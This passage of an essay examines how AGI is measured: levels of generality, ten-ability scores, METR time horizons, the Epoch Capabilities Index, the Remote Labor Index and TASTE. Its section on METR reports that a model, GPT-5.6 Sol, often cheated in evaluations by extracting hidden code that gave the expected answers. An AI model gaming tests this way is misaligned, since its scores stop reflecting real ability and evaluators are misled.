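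Morris and colleagues expect the share of tasks that counts as "most" to be very high but below 100%, and they leave the exact figure to future research. They also leave open which tasks to include and whether some should be compulsory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that no institution has a fixed procedure for revising the levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework that builds on the levels, argues that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human thinking or compare systems with people rigorously enough.

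The levels describe what a system can do, not how it does it, so the adder and the memoriser would get the same level from the published workbook, where their accuracy was the same. But Morris and colleagues want testers to keep adding tasks to any benchmark for the levels, which would expose the memoriser. They consider learning new skills essential because nobody can prepare a system for every use in advance.

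### Degrees of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call the Levels of AGI a valuable starting point, but they argue that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property". They propose five levels of generality above zero, and rate four systems:

| Level | What the agent can do | Rated systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
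| G.0: Null value | No task in any domain | – |
| G.1: Single speciality | Masters one task but cannot transfer the skill even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
| G.2: Task domain mastery | Masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3: Multiple task domain mastery | Works in several domains that require different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
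| G.4: Majority task domain mastery | Works in most domains of human thinking | – |
| G.5: Fully general | Does every human cognitive task | – |

The five gradations in Morris and colleagues' scheme are levels of performance, although *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers test agents, describes both schemes as having five gradations of generality. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen standard, which allows for degrees, but their table and conclusion use only two labels, narrow and general.

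The finer scale separates AlphaGo from a self-driving car, which the label "narrow" does not, but it is still coarse. If we divide human thinking into ten domains, a system that masters two of them and one that masters five are both at G.3, while one that masters six is at G.4. A system's level also depends on where we draw the boundaries between domains and on what counts as mastery, for which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set no threshold.

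A system can have this kind of breadth without being robust to novel problems. A developer could train it on each domain in turn until it reached G.4, and all of those domains would then be familiar. Of the five level descriptions, only G.1's mentions transfer.

### Ten abilities, one score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed from over a century of human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points:

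| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Of the ten abilities, on-the-spot reasoning is the closest to robustness, since it covers novel problems that habit alone cannot solve. But a system with no on-the-spot reasoning could still score 90% overall. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other minds, half marks for induction, and no marks for adaptation, which requires working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt.

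Many parts of the total score have pass marks, even though the total looks like a smooth scale. To earn the two points for common sense, a model must exceed 85% on one test and 80% on another, with no partial credit. A model that already exceeds 80% on the second test therefore gains two points by improving from 84% to 86% on the first, but gains nothing more by improving from 86% to 99%.

Weighting the ten abilities equally is also a choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new between sessions can be generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. If storing memories counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 80%, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 51%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the use of an ordinary average. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and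 takes the tenth root, would penalize low scores much more heavily. Because a single zero makes the result zero, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0% despite their obvious difference.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead and recommend reporting all ten scores. They also warn that a strength can hide a weakness. For example, a model with a very large working memory can keep an entire project in view and seem to remember it, but this stops working for tasks that take days or weeks. Such a system might do well until the project outgrew its working memory, then fail quite suddenly. The published scores are old, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses them.

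### METR's time horizon

The evaluation group METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

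METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. It then runs the model on each task, usually six times, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, α reflects the model's overall ability and β the steepness of the curve. To find a horizon, we set p to the chosen threshold and solve for t. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons as 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Values of about 4.13 for α and 0.70 for β reproduce both, and we can use them to extend the curve to stricter thresholds:

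| Required success rate | Time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 59 minutes |
| 80% | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 38 seconds |

The same model therefore has a horizon of an hour or of less than a minute, depending on the threshold. The last two rows are extrapolations. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The 99% horizon also depends on the shape of the curve. It would be 51 seconds if the success rate instead halved with every 59 minutes of task length. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the two kinds of curve on a set of mathematical programming problems and found that they ranked models in much the same way. It recommends treating horizons as summaries of one benchmark rather than measurements of how a model works.

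A stricter threshold can also change how fast progress seems. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. GPT-5's horizon is 2.3 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 50%, but only 1.7 times as long at 80%. If both horizons grow at the same rate, however, a stricter threshold only delays when a given length is reached. *Is there a half-life* points out that a fourfold gap equals two doublings, so at the original pace the 80% horizon would reach the current 50% horizon 14 months later.

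A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length often succeeds consistently on some and fails consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, whereas a curve like METR's would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent. Because success on a particular task is often close to all-or-nothing, much of the smooth decline in success rates as tasks get longer comes from averaging over tasks of the same length. Something other than length must explain why a model can do one two-hour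 task and not another.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A small improvement can therefore move a model's 50% horizon across this whole range. Suppose a model succeeds on 52% of two-minute tasks and 48% of half-hour tasks, which puts its 50% horizon at about 8 minutes. If its success rate then rises by three percentage points at every task length, its horizon jumps to more than half an hour. For longer tasks, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so raising the horizon tenfold from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement than raising it from 3 minutes to 30.

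### When the tasks run out

The time horizons METR measures have grown faster than its supply of long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports horizons of about 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2, 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR added the Mythos result in May 2026 and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Estimates near that limit also depend more on how the data are analysed. In a March 2026 note, METR explained that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had affected older models less.

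Deciding what counted as success also became harder. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer, and that its horizon depended heavily on how these attempts were counted. The same month, METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. For its November 2026 summary of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR relied mainly on a task about speeding up the training of a small language model, along with information from Anthropic. METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

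### Length is not novelty

A task's length, like its difficulty in general, is distinct from its unfamiliarity. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks but scored 0.5% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3's strict scoring and plain harness explain some of this contrast, but a long time horizon did not guarantee success in an unfamiliar setting.

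METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that models do worse on messier work, and expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. In some fields, task length is a poor measure of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian note that in METR's tests of video understanding, how long a task took humans correlated only weakly with AI success.

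Researchers could adapt the horizon to measure robustness by comparing familiar and unfamiliar tasks of equal length. For example, they could give a model the same programming jobs in Python and in a language with almost no published code. If its 50% horizon were four hours in Python and ten minutes in the other language, unfamiliarity would have shortened it by a factor of 24. People would also need to do the jobs in both languages, since the unfamiliar one might be slower to write.

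### One profile, several verdicts

Suppose that a system's performance in ten areas puts it at these percentiles of skilled adults: 99, 97, 95, 92, 90, 85, 60, 45, 30 and 10. We can treat each area as one task and apply Morris and colleagues' performance levels, with different rules for combining the areas:

| Rule | Result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean percentile | 70.3 | Competent |
| Median percentile | 87.5 | Competent, just short of Expert |
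| Lowest percentile | 10 | Below Competent |
| More than half the areas must reach the level | 7 reach the 50th percentile, 5 reach the 90th | Competent |
| At least half the areas must reach the level | 5 reach the 90th percentile | Expert |
| At least nine areas must reach the level | 7 reach the 50th percentile | Below Competent |

The difference between "more than half" and "at least half" is enough to change the verdict from Competent to Expert. A modest improvement could do the same. If the sixth area rises from the 85th to the 90th percentile, the median becomes 90 and six areas reach the 90th percentile, so both the median rule and the "more than half" rule now give Expert. The mean rises by only half a point. (It is a questionable measure in any case, because percentiles are ranks, and the gap in skill between the 97th and 99th may be far greater than between the 45th and 60th.)

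The system's level on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale depends on the threshold for mastery. At the 50th percentile, the system has mastered seven areas and is at G.4. At the 90th it has mastered five, which makes it G.3, and at the 99th it has mastered one, which suggests G.2. A coverage score like Hendrycks and colleagues' is 70% if each area at or above the 50th percentile earns ten points and the others earn none, but 87% if the others earn points in proportion to how close they come to the 50th percentile.

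Some designers deliberately base a system's level on its lowest result. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes levels that require an agent to pass a threshold in every family of tasks. This makes sense when one weakness can ruin the whole job, but it means that progress in other areas doesn't raise the level. For novel problems, it matters which area is weak. A system at the 10th percentile for musical judgement may still cope well with most unfamiliar work. But if it is at the 10th percentile for learning new skills, high percentiles elsewhere may reflect only how well its developers prepared it.

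### When a cut-off reflects something real

The needs of a job can set a performance threshold. Suppose you could do a task yourself in t hours, or ask an AI first and spend c hours writing the request and checking the result. If the AI succeeds with probability p and you redo its failures, using the AI takes c + (1 − p)t hours on average, which saves time when p is greater than c/t. For a one-hour task, the AI needs to succeed more than 20% of the time if requesting and checking take 12 minutes, and more than 80% of the time if they take 48 minutes.

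When nobody can check the result, the required reliability depends on the cost of failure. If a success is worth $1 and an unnoticed mistake costs $99, the AI is worth using only if it succeeds more than 99% of the time. Long projects also require high reliability at each step, as the 20-step calculation showed. These thresholds depend on the use, so the same model can meet one customer's threshold and fall short of another's.

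Employers have standards of this sort. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on the group's index of general capability, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. The Remote Labor Index likewise tests whether AI's freelance work is at least as good as a professional's. Such comparisons help show whether an organisation could hand the work over to AI, though an employer with lower standards might reach a different conclusion.

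Human parity matters most in direct competition. A chess program that improves from slightly weaker than the world champion to slightly stronger goes from losing most of their matches to winning most of them. In driving, parity still separates benefit from harm, but the effect changes gradually. Replacing human drivers with self-driving cars that have 1% fewer accidents reduces accidents by 1%, and if the cars have 1% more, accidents rise by 1%.

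Percentiles can make progress towards parity look more sudden than it is. Suppose skilled adults average 70 on a test and their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. Successive versions of a model gain five points each:

| Version | Score | Percentile | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 2nd | Below Competent |
| 2 | 65 | 16th | Below Competent |
| 3 | 70 | 50th | Competent |
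| 4 | 75 | 84th | Competent |
| 5 | 80 | 98th | Expert |

The score rises steadily, but the percentile jumps from 16 to 84 in two versions because most people's scores are close together. The level changes only twice, at boundaries that Morris and colleagues chose.

Changing the threshold can show whether performance falls gradually or abruptly. Step and Slope, the invented systems, both average 50% over six levels of unfamiliarity. At thresholds of 30%, 50% and 70%, Step passes the first three levels every time, while Slope passes four, three and two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon behaved like Slope, shrinking to a quarter of its length when the threshold rose from 50% to 80%.

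## Whether one scale can describe uneven systems

A single score or time horizon is informative only if systems that do well on some tasks tend to do well on others. AI models mostly do, but their results can be very uneven. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. But it completed only about a fifth of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard. Robustness could be one quantity that some tasks need more of than others, or several quantities that grow at different rates.

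### Scores that rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and suggested that a single general ability explained this. Psychologists now use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many tests. If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the largest common factor accounts for a share (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variation in scores. With five tests, that is 20% if the tests are unrelated, 60% if r is 0.5 and 100% if r is 1.

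A single general factor typically explains 40–60% of the variance in people's test scores, and a larger share in language models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found 66% across 12 tests, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across ten benchmarks and 156 models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90% across five benchmarks, but with only 19 models.

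Part of that 90% arises because newer models are better at everything. Krakauer therefore subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, so that each model was compared with what was usual for its release date. The average correlation was then 0.71, and the common factor still accounted for 77% of the variation. So a model that is unusually good at mathematics for its release date tends to be unusually good at programming too.

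A common factor that explains 77% of the variance in scores still predicts a model's score on a single test imprecisely. If we guess the score from the model's position on that factor, our typical error will still be about half (√0.23, or 48%) of what it would be if we guessed the average score for every model.

Krakauer also argues that the common factor has weakened, from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived. The second figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer accepts that it proves nothing statistically. Those models also scored near the maximum on several tests, which left little room for differences in overall ability to show and made small differences between tests count for more.

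After removing the common factor, Krakauer found that most pairs of tests were negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24, and took this as a sign of hidden specialisation. But removing the factor itself produces negative correlations, because it is much like subtracting each model's average score, so the remainders must add up to about zero. With five tests, the average correlation would be about −0.25 even if the rest of the variation were random noise. The two pairs that remained positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests a weaker second dimension underneath the common factor.

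### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models rarely take all the same tests, and old tests stop being useful once most models do well on them. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale to get around this. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

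expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

For example, suppose two invented tests each have a slope of 0.1. Model A, at 140 on the index, scored 50% on Test 1 and 27% on Test 2, so the tests have difficulties of 140 and 150. Model B took only Test 2 and scored 50%, which puts its capability at 150. The formula predicts that B would score 73% on Test 1. In practice, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives a range of plausible values for each.

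Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These values are arbitrary, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than GPT-5. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Hong reported later that month that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2.

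Steady growth in capability can look sudden on a benchmark with a steep slope. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML 0.08. A model has to gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do so on WeirdML. The best models gained 24 points in the 15 months between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2. At that pace, the rise would take about eight months on ARC-AGI and almost two years on WeirdML.

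We cannot use the index to test whether capability is one quantity, because its formula is based on that assumption. If Model B took Test 1 and scored 40% instead of the predicted 73%, the index's estimates would shift to reduce the mismatch, and B's single number would not show that it was unusually weak on Test 1.

### What else could produce a common factor

Suppose three developers each train a model in mathematics, programming and biology, and that nothing learned in one subject helps with another. The first developer spends $1 million on each subject, the second $2 million and the third $3 million. If each million adds 20 points to the score in that subject, the three models score 20, 40 and 60 respectively in every subject. Scores in the three subjects are then perfectly correlated, and one factor accounts for all the variation, even though the skills are unrelated.

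Real models share many such influences, since their developers use similar internet text and pay attention to the same benchmarks. Size also affects their abilities. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an early factor analysis of 29 models, found three related abilities rather than one. The largest, comprehension, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

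A common factor may also depend on which tests are used. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its strong common factor partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* suggests that its factor may reflect achievement, meaning learned knowledge and skill, more than intelligence. If so, a high score on the factor is weak evidence of how well a model handles problems its training did not cover.

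Training a model on one subject and testing whether it improves at others can separate shared effort from shared ability. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues did this with a 14-billion-parameter model, using only mathematics. The model's gains carried over to other subjects when they rewarded it for correct answers, but it often got worse elsewhere when they trained it to imitate worked solutions. They also examined more than 20 existing models with extra training in reasoning, and most of those that had improved at mathematics had not improved much at other things. Some of the common factor is therefore probably real transfer, but how much depends on the training method.

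### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can do whole jobs that clients have paid for. It contains 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video production, game development and data analysis, each with the client's brief, any files needed for the work, and the result a professional delivered. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private and use them for scoring.

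Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. About 46% of the AI deliverables were poor, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files, and some had several of these faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

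The agents differed in ways that the pass mark did not show. The researchers also had people choose the better of two agents' attempts, and converted the choices into chess-style ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Manus was rated 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, so the odds in favour of Manus were 10^(98/400), or about 1.8 to 1, although both agents failed at least 97% of the projects.

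Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported an automation rate of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A single scale can allow for Astra's 21% here and 98% on FrontierMath if freelance projects are simply harder for AI, so the contrast doesn't prove that Astra has two separate abilities.

A rough calculation supports this. Fitting the index formula to Astra (169 on the index, 21% of projects completed) and Fable 5.2 (174 and 41.3%) gives the Remote Labor Index a difficulty of about 176 and a slope of about 0.19. The formula then predicts that GPT-5, at 150, would complete 0.7% of the 230 projects, or about two. GPT-5 completed 1.7%, or about four. Three models are too few for a serious test, but these results give no reason to abandon a single scale.

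The contrast is a bigger problem for a scale that includes people. Most people could not solve even one of the FrontierMath problems, whereas ordinary freelancers completed these projects for a few hundred dollars. The order of difficulty for AI is therefore very different from the order for people, which is what commentators mean when they call AI "jagged". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business-school professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". However, people are jagged too. The human standard of 100% describes a whole labour market rather than one person, because the professionals each worked in their own speciality. An architect who had to make a game's sound effects might well do worse than Fable 5.2.

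### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge research proposals, an ability with no answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher gave scores at least two points apart and was confident about both. A model has to say which proposal that researcher preferred.

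Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and the other 18 models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Those 18 included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at general tasks for AI agents. TASTE scores have hardly risen while models have improved greatly elsewhere, so TASTE doesn't seem to fit on the same scale as the other tests.

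The test is too small to be sure that Fable 5 did better than guessing. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average, which is what Fable 5 scored. However, its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence that the result was more than luck.

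The human figure of 77% also calls for caution, because it applies only to pairs selected for having a clear winner. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. They had 90 minutes to consider 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, before discussing them. A reader who commented on *TASTE* doubted that either people or models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

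Part of the models' difficulty came from applying the wrong standard. In some pairs, both proposals address the same research question, and models tended to prefer the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs that addressed different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. A score below chance can therefore mean that a model is judging consistently but by a different standard from the researchers'.

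To avoid relying on a few people's preferences, *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, so the difference doesn't seem to be a sign of originality. Even "research taste" seems to involve separate skills, and models are better at finding a direction than at turning it into a plan.

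### Are models limited by what they know?

*ARC-AGI-3* explains this unevenness by arguing that reasoning models do well where they have enough knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly. In such fields, developers can train a model on the chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. On this account, "jagged intelligence" is imprecise, because models are strong wherever developers have supplied the necessary data and checks, and weak elsewhere. Human reasoning, by contrast, "is *not* bound by domain knowledge".

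Human skills also carry over unevenly between fields, so the contrast with people is too strong. In 1983 James Voss and colleagues asked experts on Soviet politics, chemistry professors and students how they would raise Soviet crop production. The experts gave long analyses of the problem's causes, but the chemists, who presumably reasoned well in their own field, answered much as the students did. Other skills do carry over. In 1999 Christian Schunn and John Anderson asked psychologists and students to design experiments on memory. Memory researchers and psychologists from other specialties shared some good habits that the students lacked, such as designing experiments to test the competing theories, but only the memory researchers had the more specific skills.

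People can also fail to use knowledge they have just acquired. In the early 1980s Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. Only about 30% of them solved the problem without a hint, compared with about 75% of those told the story might help.

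So human reasoning also depends heavily on knowledge. The foundation could still argue that people learn a new field from fewer examples, or with less exact feedback. But the researchers' low agreement in TASTE suggests that people's judgement is also unreliable where nobody can check the answers.

The knowledge half of the explanation fits recent models poorly. GPT-6 Astra did extremely well on the private games of ARC-AGI-3, which require almost no specialist knowledge. Before the test came out, ARC Prize expected AI to need more actions than people even in games it could finish. With OpenAI's software, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the typical human player. Practice on similar games may have helped, but Astra had no prior knowledge of these particular ones.

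The feedback half is better supported. People can check exactly whether a player has completed a game level or a mathematical proof is valid, but not whether one research proposal is better than another. The Remote Labor Index is a partial counterexample, because it includes work such as logos and floor plans, whose quality has no exact check. Logos and sound effects were among the few things that AI already did well in 2025, and Fable 5.2's 41.3% must include much work that only people can judge. However, developers can pay people to grade such work and train models on the grades, so exact feedback may be unnecessary where approximate feedback is plentiful.

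### A missing ability or a profile with gaps

If models lack a single general ability, as Stuart Armstrong believes, the common factor mainly measures how much training they have had, and each weakness needs its own training. The rise on the Remote Labor Index would then come from training on similar jobs, and the success rate would drop again on new kinds of jobs. Mazeika and colleagues describe this pattern with electronic calculators, which replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the new jobs those people moved to. But they argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without overfitting to the test, would probably have the general skills to do new jobs as well.

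If models instead have uneven abilities and general progress is filling the gaps, newer models should also improve at work that nobody trained them to do. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a large freelance platform, so researchers could look for this improvement in the other 41. They would need projects that newer models had not practised and that were about as hard for people as those in the index. If Fable 5.2 completed about 40% of these too, its ability would seem fairly general, but if it completed 5%, its score on the index would mostly reflect preparation.

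Astra's success on unfamiliar games and the rapid progress on freelance work both count against the idea that AI systems are missing a single ability, unless that ability is narrower than coping with novel problems. That ability could be judgement without reliable feedback, which would explain why TASTE scores have stayed low. In the games, ARC Prize noticed a "binary-like pattern" in which a model that has understood the rules generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Success could therefore be close to all-or-nothing on each game while the number of games a model understands grows gradually.

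TASTE would need more pairs to show whether its gap is closing. Reliably detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% takes about 200 pairs, roughly twice as many as TASTE has.
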